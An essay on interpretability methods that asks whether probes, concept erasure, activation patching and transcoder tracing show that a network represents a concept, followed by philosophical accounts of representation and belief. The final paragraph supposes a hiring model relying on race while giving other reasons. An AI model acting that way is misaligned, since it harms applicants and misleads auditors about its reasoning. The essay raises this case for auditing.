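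Shen and colleagues also tested whether probes for grammar only detect word identity. They gave the encoding probe syntactic properties along with fastText vectors, which are lists of numbers that reflect how each word is generally used. Leaving out the syntactic properties increased the error for both the text and the speech models, although leaving out the word vectors increased it more. They concluded that grammar contributes something beyond word identity.

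That conclusion is reasonable for the syntactic properties as a set, but it doesn't show that BERT has a feature for any particular one. The set included part of speech, word position and sentence length. BERT receives each word's position as input, so position alone could account for some of the increase in error. The fastText vectors are also the same for a word like "bank" in every sentence, so if BERT distinguishes the word's meanings in context, some of that information may correlate with syntax and be counted as syntactic.

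This problem affects all encoding probes. If we had left out exclamation marks, we would have credited the verdict with 64 per cent of the variance. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) adds that a richer set of properties usually fits better even when it explains little. For example, a list of every letter in a sentence would almost certainly predict activations better than a few grammatical labels. A concept can also explain little of the variance but still strongly affect the network's output, since later layers may amplify a weak signal.

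### Erasing the intermediate

If a probe detects B only through A, removing A from the activations should make the probe fail. If B has its own feature, a probe retrained after the removal should still detect B. When B is composed of several ingredients, researchers need to erase all of them together.

The standard method is LEACE, which makes the smallest change to the activations that removes their covariance with a concept. *LEACE* (2023) gives a particularly simple version for cases where the value of A is known for every input. With A at 0 or 1, it amounts to

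h′ = h − (m₁ − m₀)(A − p),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average activations with and without A, and p is the share of inputs with A. This gives the two groups the same average. A standard linear probe can then predict A no better than by ignoring the activations.

However, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a non-linear probe may still recover A. If it also finds B, it may be using what remains of A. So researchers should check how well the same kind of probe can find A after the erasure, rather than relying on the result for linear probes.

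Erasing A can also remove much of a genuine feature for B. This can happen even when their directions are at right angles, if A and B correlate. Suppose that A and B are each +1 or −1 and agree 90 per cent of the time, and that B's own feature has the value B plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Before the erasure, a probe that reads this feature is right 97.7 per cent of the time. Since the covariance between A and B is 0.8, LEACE subtracts 0.8A from the feature:

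| | Share of inputs | Size of the signal before | Size of the signal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 90% | 1 | 0.2 |
| A and B disagree | 10% | 1 | 1.8 |

The signal still points the right way in every case, but in most cases it is now weaker than the noise. The best accuracy the feature allows falls to about 69 per cent. A researcher might conclude that the probe had mostly been reading A, when it had been reading B all along.

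*Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) constructs a more extreme case, in which LEACE reduces the activations to zero and so removes everything they contained, including two factors that covaried only slightly with the intended target. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) also reports that erasing objects and styles noticeably damaged other concepts, and warns that such damage is especially likely when those concepts correlate or overlap with the target.

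We can correct for the correlation by working out A's direction separately within each value of B. For example, we could compare favourable reviews with exclamation marks to favourable reviews without them, and do the same for unfavourable ones. The differences would then come only from A. Klein erased the intermediate in roughly this way before training new probes. For one model, the effect of gender on the probe for surgeons and nurses fell from 22 to 7 per cent of the gap between the two, while the probe remained equally accurate. This is decent evidence that something other than gender distinguishes the occupations in the activations.

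But this method still damages B if the two directions overlap. When the overlap is 0.8, removing v from u leaves u with only 60 per cent of its length. Some variants of erasure preserve the covariance between the activations and a chosen label. They are useful for removing gender from a system that classifies occupations, but choosing B as the label would make a poor test for a feature for B, since the method would protect what the test is meant to detect.

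The direction a probe finds may also differ from the concept's own. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that even in a setup designed to favour the right answer, a trained probe put some weight on features other than the concept's own. Erasing the direction of a probe for A may therefore remove something else and leave part of A behind.

For composition, the result also depends on how researchers score the new probe. In the earlier example, country accounted for 91 per cent of the variance in latitude. Even if a network had a latitude feature, erasing the countries linearly would leave only the differences within each country, so we might expect an R² of at most about 0.09 across all places. Scoring the probe within each country would give a clearer answer.

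### Changing the concept while holding the intermediate fixed

Researchers can also change the activations and observe the network's output. Changing A is usually not enough to show what represents B. If the later layers use exclamation marks to predict a reviewer's star rating, switching on the feature for exclamation marks will raise the prediction whether or not the network also has a feature for favourable reviews. The Othello experiments had a similar weakness, because changing a disc's colour also changed whose disc it was.

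A better test is to change the activation along B's direction while keeping the activation along A's direction fixed. If the two directions overlap, we can do this by moving the activations along u − (cos θ)v, where u and v are the unit vectors for B and A and θ is the angle between them. If B has its own feature and later layers use it, output related to B should change while output related only to A stays the same. If the network has only A, no direction carries information about B once A is fixed. If the network composes B from other features, only changing those features should have an effect.

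If the intervention has no effect, the network may still have a feature for B, because it may represent B in more than one place or another part of the network may compensate for the change. The location of a successful intervention can also be misleading. Ivanova and colleagues point out that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer would harm a network's performance even if the network processed parts of speech several layers later.

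A change in the output isn't conclusive either, especially when researchers searched for a direction that has a large effect. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy part of the activations from one run to the other. Distributed alignment search learns a direction along which copying activations changes the output as if B had changed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along such a direction can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

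Their simplest example is a network that returns its input x. Its middle layer has three units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so normally only the third unit carries the number to the output. If we run the network on 1 and copy activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the same output as a run on 5 without changing the third unit.

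Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2, an early language model. If a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John hand something to somebody, the model normally continues with "Mary", the name that appeared only once. It relies partly on whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to reverse this information in one part of a layer. Copying the activations along that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 per cent, but copying all the activations in that part increased it by 8 per cent.

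They then removed the portion of the direction that has no effect on later parts of the model. At least three quarters of the dimensions in that part of the layer have no such effect. The remainder of the direction reduced the preference by only 13.5 per cent, so most of the original effect had depended on the removed portion. They did the same for a direction in the main stream of activations that passes between layers. It reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent before the removal, which means the preference switched to the wrong name on average, and by 127.5 per cent afterwards. Because most of its effect remained, this second direction is a much better candidate for a real feature.

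Even so, copying that whole stream reduced the preference by only 123.6 per cent, less than copying the trained direction did. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how part of the activations can have a larger effect than the whole. If we divide a change into parts at right angles to each other, their effects approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In one language model, copying a trained direction for a film review's sentiment had about three times the effect of copying everything at the last stage before the output. The rest of the change must therefore have had an opposite effect about twice as large as that of the whole.

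Distributed alignment search is often trained to favor directions with larger effects, so it tends to find directions whose effect exceeds that of copying the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the effect of copying the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend using that effect as a reference because copying requires no training. A larger effect from a trained direction is not, by itself, stronger evidence that the direction carries the concept. They also note that other researchers dispute that inactive pathways explain the excess. Whatever the explanation, an intervention that produces the expected answer may not be using the feature that normally produces it.

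### Tracing what feeds the probe

The remaining test works backwards from the probe's score to the features that contribute to it. Tiwari and colleagues did a version of this by dividing a truth probe into features from one layer. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) also traced contributions across layers. They replaced the main non-linear part of each layer with a transcoder, a model trained to reproduce that part's output using a few active features from a large dictionary, so they could follow each feature's contribution forward to the probe.

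If B has its own feature, the trace should include a feature that responds to B even when A stays the same. If the probe relies on a correlation, the trace should lead to features for A. If B is composed from its ingredients, several features for those ingredients should feed the probe directly, without an earlier feature that combines them.

Palit and colleagues traced probes for four concepts in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. The two most informative features for the toxicity probe were in the first layer. One responded to insults about people's intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs. The most informative feature for the sentiment probe appeared for 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active for positive and negative ones, so it probably detected the type of text. A feature for the reasoning probe responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual". It appeared for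 71 prompts that required reasoning and for none that required only memory, which suggests that the wording of the questions was enough to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

For the truth probe, one informative feature responded to place names, another to factual claims in the style of news reports, and a third to proper names and academic institutions. These look like correlates of truth in the statements the researchers used. The place-name feature can't distinguish "The capital of France is Paris" from "The capital of France is Berlin", because both contain place names. Some other feature or combination of features must account for the difference, and a list of contributing features doesn't show how they combine.

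A network can have a genuine feature for B even if we find simpler features further back, because it has to compute B from something. In Othello-GPT, small rules about particular squares help determine whose disc is where, and later layers use the result. Likewise, a network could detect insults and slurs and use them to compute a feature for toxicity, which the probe then reads. A trace supports composition only if it shows that the simpler features are first combined in the probe.

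Palit and colleagues also removed features to check the traces. Removing the features that fed only the toxicity probe lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the model's most likely next word for any prompt. Removing features that affected only the next word changed that word for every prompt but hardly changed the probe's score. They conclude that the model uses separate mechanisms to represent a concept and to produce its output.

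This conclusion is probably too strong. They chose the two sets because each contained features that contributed to one result and not the other, so a large difference was likely. The next word may also have little to do with the concept. A model can correctly continue a report about an abusive message with "removed" whether or not it has detected that the message is toxic. The separation was also weaker for truth. Removing the features specific to the truth probe lowered its score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next word for 25 per cent of prompts. Removing the features shared by both traces lowered the score to 2.9 and changed the next word for 67 per cent. In the even smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truth probe had almost no effect on its score.

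A trace also depends on the transcoder. If its dictionary has no feature for B, or merges B with something else, the trace can't show B separately even if the original network represents it separately. Palit and colleagues also made the four probe directions perpendicular to one another before tracing them. This makes the traces easier to compare, but it may hide overlap between concepts such as toxicity and sentiment.

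### What the three hypotheses predict

Correlation and composition give similar results in several of these tests, so researchers may learn that B probably has no feature of its own before they learn which alternative is correct. The predictions below assume that researchers have identified all the relevant intermediates and that their edits and erasures affect nothing else.

| Test | B has its own feature | The network has only A, which correlates with B | The probe computes B from several ingredients |
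|---|---|---|---|
| Break the correlation, or edit only A | A new probe still finds B. Edits to A have little effect on it unless the directions overlap. | A new probe does no better than chance. Edits to A move the old probe's output. | A new probe fails where the ingredients don't determine B. Edits to an ingredient can move the output even if B stays the same. |
| Use random labels | Selectivity can be high, but may be low if the activations also identify each input. | Selectivity can be high. | Selectivity can be high, but is low if the false labels follow the ingredients. |
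| Predict the activations from several concepts | Leaving out B increases the error. | Leaving out B makes no difference if A is included. | Leaving out B makes no difference if all the ingredients are included. |
| Erase A and probe again | The probe still finds B, perhaps less well. | The probe does no better than chance. | The probe fails once all the ingredients are gone. |
| Change B's direction and hold A fixed | Output related to B changes, if later layers use the feature. | There is no separate direction for B to change. | Output related to B changes only if the ingredients change. |
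| Trace what feeds the probe | One feature responds to B even when A is fixed. | The trace leads to features for A. | Several ingredients feed the probe, which is the first place they combine. |

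## Does a concept carried only through others count as represented?

Researchers could agree on the results of all these tests and still disagree about whether a network represents latitude, because philosophers and neuroscientists have set different conditions for representation. A concept that a network carries only through other concepts meets some of these conditions but not others.

The network with three country features is a convenient case. A probe predicted latitude from them with an R² of 0.91, using the countries' average latitudes (60, 40 and 20 degrees north) as weights. But the same features could feed very different later layers:

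- In a *phrasebook* model, later layers use the country only to predict which language and currency a text will mention.
- In an *almanac* model, they also use it to predict words about weather and daylight. Each country has its own separate connection to each word.
- In a *map* model, a later layer adds the features up into a single number, 60, 40 or 20. The predictions about weather and daylight, and about which of two places is further north, all depend on that number.

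The probe scores 0.91 on all three models, because it reads the country features and ignores what happens to them afterwards.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1983 paper "Styles of Mental Representation" distinguishes three ways a system can hold information. Information is explicit if the system contains a physical item that stands for it, like a sentence in a file, and has some mechanism for reading that item. It is implicit if it follows logically from the explicit information. A program that stores Euclid's axioms holds all his theorems implicitly, including any it will never prove. Tacit information is know-how built into the way a system works. For example, a pocket calculator can add without looking up a stored rule for addition.

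The country is explicit in all three models, and latitude is explicit in the map model once a layer has added up the features. Latitude is not implicit in the phrasebook model under Dennett's definition, because "this town is in the northern country" implies "this town is at about 60 degrees north" only with the further premise that the northern country is at about 60 degrees north. The phrasebook model doesn't contain that premise anywhere, and the premise reached the probe through the researcher's labels.

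Latitude in the almanac model is closest to tacit information. The model's weather predictions reflect how far north each country is, but the model has no state dedicated to latitude.

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, proposed in 1990 that information is more explicit the less work it takes to retrieve. The numeral 70 and its binary equivalent, 1000110, both imply that the number is divisible by ten. This is obvious from 70, but most people would have to do some arithmetic to work it out from 1000110.

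Some neuroscientists use a similar standard and call information explicit if a linear decoder can extract it, since a single neuron could in principle compute the same weighted sum. By this standard, latitude is explicit even in the phrasebook model, because retrieving it takes three multiplications and two additions once the weights are known. But the standard ignores the work of finding the weights, and the phrasebook model has no procedure for retrieving latitude at all. If explicitness depends on how much work retrieval takes for the model itself, latitude isn't explicit there.

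### Decoding the brain

Neuroscientists met the same problem with brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers train a classifier on the pattern across voxels to predict, for instance, what a person is looking at. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) examine what they call the decoder's dictum, the claim that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. They argue that the dictum is false because a classifier can use information that the brain does not.

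A dispute over line orientation shows how hard it can be to tell what a classifier has detected. In 2005, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong showed people striped patterns at eight orientations, and trained a classifier to identify the orientation from activity in early visual cortex. Neurons there respond most strongly to particular orientations, and those that respond to the same orientation sit together in columns. But the columns are less than a millimetre wide and the voxels were 3 millimetres wide, so each voxel covered columns for many orientations. Kamitani and Tong suggested that each voxel happened to contain slightly more of the columns for some orientations than for others, and that the classifier combined these small biases.

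Other researchers suspected that the classifier was relying on a coarser pattern of activity. When stripes fill a round window, the contrast at the window's edge varies with the direction of the stripes. Different orientations could therefore produce more activity in different parts of the brain's map of the visual field, and a classifier could identify the orientation from the location of the activity. In 2018, Zvi Roth, David Heeger and Elisha Merriam changed how the stripes faded out at the edges, and the orientation preferences they measured with fMRI changed too.

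If the coarser explanation is right, the classifier decoded orientation through position, much as a probe can decode latitude through country. Visual cortex does represent orientation, as recordings from single neurons had established decades earlier. The dictum would therefore have led to a true conclusion, but from poor evidence.

Ritchie and colleagues suggest improving the dictum by linking decoding to behaviour. If people were slower to categorise the images whose brain patterns lie closest to the classifier's boundary, for example, that would be better evidence that the brain uses the information. Under a similar requirement, latitude wouldn't count as represented in the phrasebook model, because nothing the model does depends on how far north a place is. Latitude could still count in the almanac model, which predicts "snow" more often when the decoded latitude is higher.

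### Information, use and error

On the most permissive account of representation, carrying information about something is enough to represent it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that informational theories explain why probes are relevant to what a language model represents. All three models carry information about latitude, so on this account they would all represent it.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds two conditions. The system must use the information to perform its task, and the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. Harding describes the three conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition.

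A successful probe is enough to meet the information condition. To test for use, researchers would change the activations for one input so that they carry less information about the property but are otherwise unchanged. If the system then does worse at its task, it was using the information. To test for misrepresentation, they would move the activations towards the correct label and see whether the system does better. Harding imagines that the text model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If this is because BERT has encoded "waltzes" as a verb, moving the activations towards "noun" should make it more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

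Nobody knows exactly how later layers interpret activations, so Harding uses probes as proxies for them. An intervention has to affect every successful probe that is a plausible proxy, because a single probe can mislead. In the three-country network, the features for a place in the northern country are (1, 0, 0). Consider two probes for latitude:

60x₁ + 40x₂ + 20x₃

40 + 20x₁ − 20x₃

Both latitude probes give 60, 40 and 20 for the three countries. Adding 0.1 to every feature for the northern country gives (1.1, 0.1, 0.1). The northern feature still exceeds the others by 1, so a probe that compares the features will identify the same country. One latitude probe now gives 72, while the other still gives 60. A researcher who had only the probe that gives 72 would think the intervention had changed the latitude but not the country.

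No intervention can do that reliably in this network, because the activations carry information about latitude only through country. Harding argues that if researchers can't change either property without changing the other, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which one the activations represent.

But countries can share a latitude. Suppose we add a fourth country, also at 40 degrees, with its own language. Switching off the middle country's feature and turning on the new country's changes the country but not the decoded latitude. If the model then predicts a different language, it must be using the country for that task. Its predictions about snow may stay the same, as they would if it used latitude. Harding's conditions are relative to a task, so the activations could represent country for predicting language even if it is unclear what they represent for predicting snow.

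We can apply the test for misrepresentation to a town at 50 degrees, in the south of the northern country, which the probe places at 60. Changing the features from (1, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0) corrects the decoded latitude and probably improves the almanac model's weather predictions. This looks like evidence that the model had misrepresented the town's latitude. But the activations are now split between two countries, and the model may predict the wrong language. Harding's test requires a change that corrects the latitude without disturbing the country, which would be possible if the network had a separate feature for latitude.

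### Information through a stand-in

Yetman is more willing to count concepts that a system carries indirectly as represented. Even if a probe has found only a correlate of its target, the activations still carry information about the target. Yetman compares this with V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision. Firing there most directly indicates patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes it as information about objects.

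This comparison supports the claim that the map model represents latitude, since its later layers process the country features as information about latitude, but it doesn't support the same claim about the phrasebook model, where no later layer does anything comparable. Yetman's conditions exclude latitude from what the phrasebook model represents, because they require the information to enable robust behaviour related to the thing represented. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but doesn't represent the ink to someone who uses the map only to find their way around the city.

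Yetman recognises that a probe might decode something that the network can't use, so a very complex probe would be weak evidence. A simple linear probe is supposed to be better evidence, because the network could surely do anything that such a simple probe can. But this shows only that the network could learn to compute latitude. The phrasebook model hasn't learned to, and without further training its outputs can't depend on latitude in a relevant way.

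The almanac model probably meets all four of Yetman's conditions. Its country features carry information about latitude, and they cause it to predict snow and late sunsets in the right places across a wide range of sentences. Its success is robust when we compare towns in different countries, but not towns within one country. Yetman accepts that whether behaviour is robust depends on the task and the environment.

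Unlike Harding, Yetman doesn't require the possibility of misrepresentation. Harding, like Shea, wants misrepresentation to explain failure. Yetman replies that someone who aligns an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but still has a map. If a map model reads its latitude number backwards and predicts snow for the southern country, erasing the number would improve its snow predictions. The number would therefore fail Harding's test for use on that task, but on Yetman's account it could still represent latitude.

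Harding could answer that the backwards model is very good at a different task, such as describing a world with a cold south. Yetman thinks that tying representation to particular tasks makes it less useful for explanation. A map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, not just how they make one journey.

### What would the model believe?

A model might represent latitude without believing anything about it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for belief. They look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and that meets each standard to a reasonable degree:

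- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: they fit together logically and survive rephrasing.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the marks to decide what to output.

To illustrate use, they imagine researchers pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella to someone going out in the rain, this is evidence that it was using the mark.

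To believe that a town is north of the 50th parallel, the model would have to mark that sentence as true. It should also mark "The town is south of the 50th parallel" as false, and use these marks when it writes about the town. Neither the phrasebook model nor the almanac model has a state that does this. The map model comes closer because it has a number for latitude, but using that number to predict snow doesn't amount to marking a sentence as true or false.

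Uniformity is the most unusual of the standards, because it depends partly on the people studying the model. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement. If truth had a different direction for every subject, the model as a whole might still track truth in some sense, but researchers couldn't decode its beliefs on a new subject. With better tools, they might find a single method that works for all these directions, and the same model would then be more uniform. This standard is closer to Egan's view that content is a useful gloss than to Shea's view that a system's own workings and history determine it. It is reasonable for judging a measuring method, but odd for judging what the model represents, since that doesn't change when researchers improve their tools.

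Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, also wants researchers to find out more than which concepts are active. The concepts of killing and of humans could both be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know whether the system believes a proposition or has it as a goal. Chalmers proposes a "thought log", a running record of a system's judgements, goals and other attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning and a judgement, with a credence of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win.

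It is unclear how much such a log should include. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who used probes to find names and countries in a model's activations and worked out which ones the model had linked. This let them decode propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The log could also include the proposition that Greg lives north of the equator, which follows from Italy's location. But anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless consequences of it, and Chalmers suggests restricting the log to active judgements or the most significant attitudes. Under that restriction, a log of the phrasebook model would include countries but not latitudes.

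Chalmers also considers the objection that correlations are easy to find, so a successful probe doesn't guarantee that a model specifically represents what the probe decodes. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, notes that a probe's performance depends on the probe chosen and its training data, as well as on the model. Chalmers replies that interventions can strengthen the case that a model represents something, as when researchers edited Othello-GPT's activations to change the colour of a disc.

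This reply only partly succeeds, because changing the disc's colour also changed whose disc it was. The effects of interventions can be ambiguous in the same way as correlations. In the almanac model, changing the northern country to the southern one makes "snow" less likely, as we would also expect from a change of latitude.

### Facts or the word "represent"

If carrying information is enough for representation, even the phrasebook model represents latitude, but none of the more demanding accounts supports that. The map model has a number that varies with latitude and guides several kinds of prediction. On nearly all the accounts, that number is a good candidate for a representation of latitude, as long as the question isn't about belief. The accounts differ most on the almanac model. Latitude probably counts as represented there under Yetman's conditions, but Harding's may leave this indeterminate,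 and on Dennett's classification latitude is at most tacitly represented.

We have stipulated everything relevant about how the almanac model works, so no experiment could show that Yetman is right about it and Harding wrong. Chalmers holds that there are several notions close to "belief", so disputes over which of them is really belief are at least partly verbal. The same seems true of "represent". We could use *carries* for having information about latitude, *uses* for having latitude-related behaviour that depends on this information, and *has a feature for* when a single state tracks latitude for several purposes. The almanac model then carries and uses information about latitude but has no feature for it. If someone accepts all this and still asks whether the model represents latitude, their question is mostly about the word "represent".

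Some of the disagreement is about what a theory of representation is for. Harding wants misrepresentation to explain why a model failed on a particular input, while Yetman wants representation to explain behaviour across many tasks. These aims can justify different definitions even when everyone agrees on the connections inside the network.

For a real model such as Llama 2, much of the disagreement is factual, and researchers can settle that part by experiment, whatever they decide to call representation. The probes that Gurnee and Tegmark trained do not show whether the model's later layers work like the phrasebook, the almanac or the map, and it could use different methods for different tasks. Someone who claims that the model represents latitude may expect it to compare two towns in the same country, or to apply newly learned information about a new country's location to questions about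 daylight. Someone who thinks it has only country features will expect it to fail at least the first test.

### Explaining and predicting

Sometimes we can predict a model's outputs without knowing how it produces them. The almanac and map models could give the same probability to "snow" in every sentence about the three countries. The rule "the further north, the more snow" and a list of the countries with a number beside each would then predict both models' outputs equally well.

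Suppose the models cover 200 countries and 20 words about weather and daylight. The almanac model needs 4,000 connections, one for each pair of a country and a word. The map model needs only 220, of which 200 turn countries into latitudes and 20 connect latitude with the words. If a researcher changes the latitude that the map model assigns to one country, the predictions for all 20 words change together. The researcher would have to change 20 connections separately in the almanac model to get the same result.

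So latitude explains the map model's outputs in a way that it doesn't explain the almanac model's. In the map model, 20 predictions have a common cause inside the network, whereas in the almanac model they follow the same pattern only because training fitted each one to a world in which weather and daylight vary with latitude.

Chalmers describes a similar experiment on a real model. Researchers edited GPT-J, an openly available language model, so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower. But when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", it didn't answer "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had changed more than a single stored completion, but it hadn't produced a belief that the model could apply in both directions.

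Chalmers accepts that a description of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than a list of its beliefs and goals. He thinks the list can still explain things the algorithm leaves obscure, because it gives reasons and captures generalisations that people can understand. This is plausible when the generalisation corresponds to something inside the system, as it does in the map model. Describing the almanac model in terms of latitude is still a convenient summary, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to edit the model.

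The difference can matter in practice. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss using language models to interview job applicants, and warn that a model might rely on race while giving other reasons for its recommendations. Suppose such a model never receives an applicant's race but can infer it from names and postcodes. An auditor can detect bias by comparing the model's recommendations across groups, but to correct it, the auditor needs to know how the model uses the names and postcodes. If each affects the recommendation separately, hiding the postcode will remove the postcode's contribution to the bias. If the model combines them into a feature that works like a category of race, it may still be able to compute much the same category from the name alone.
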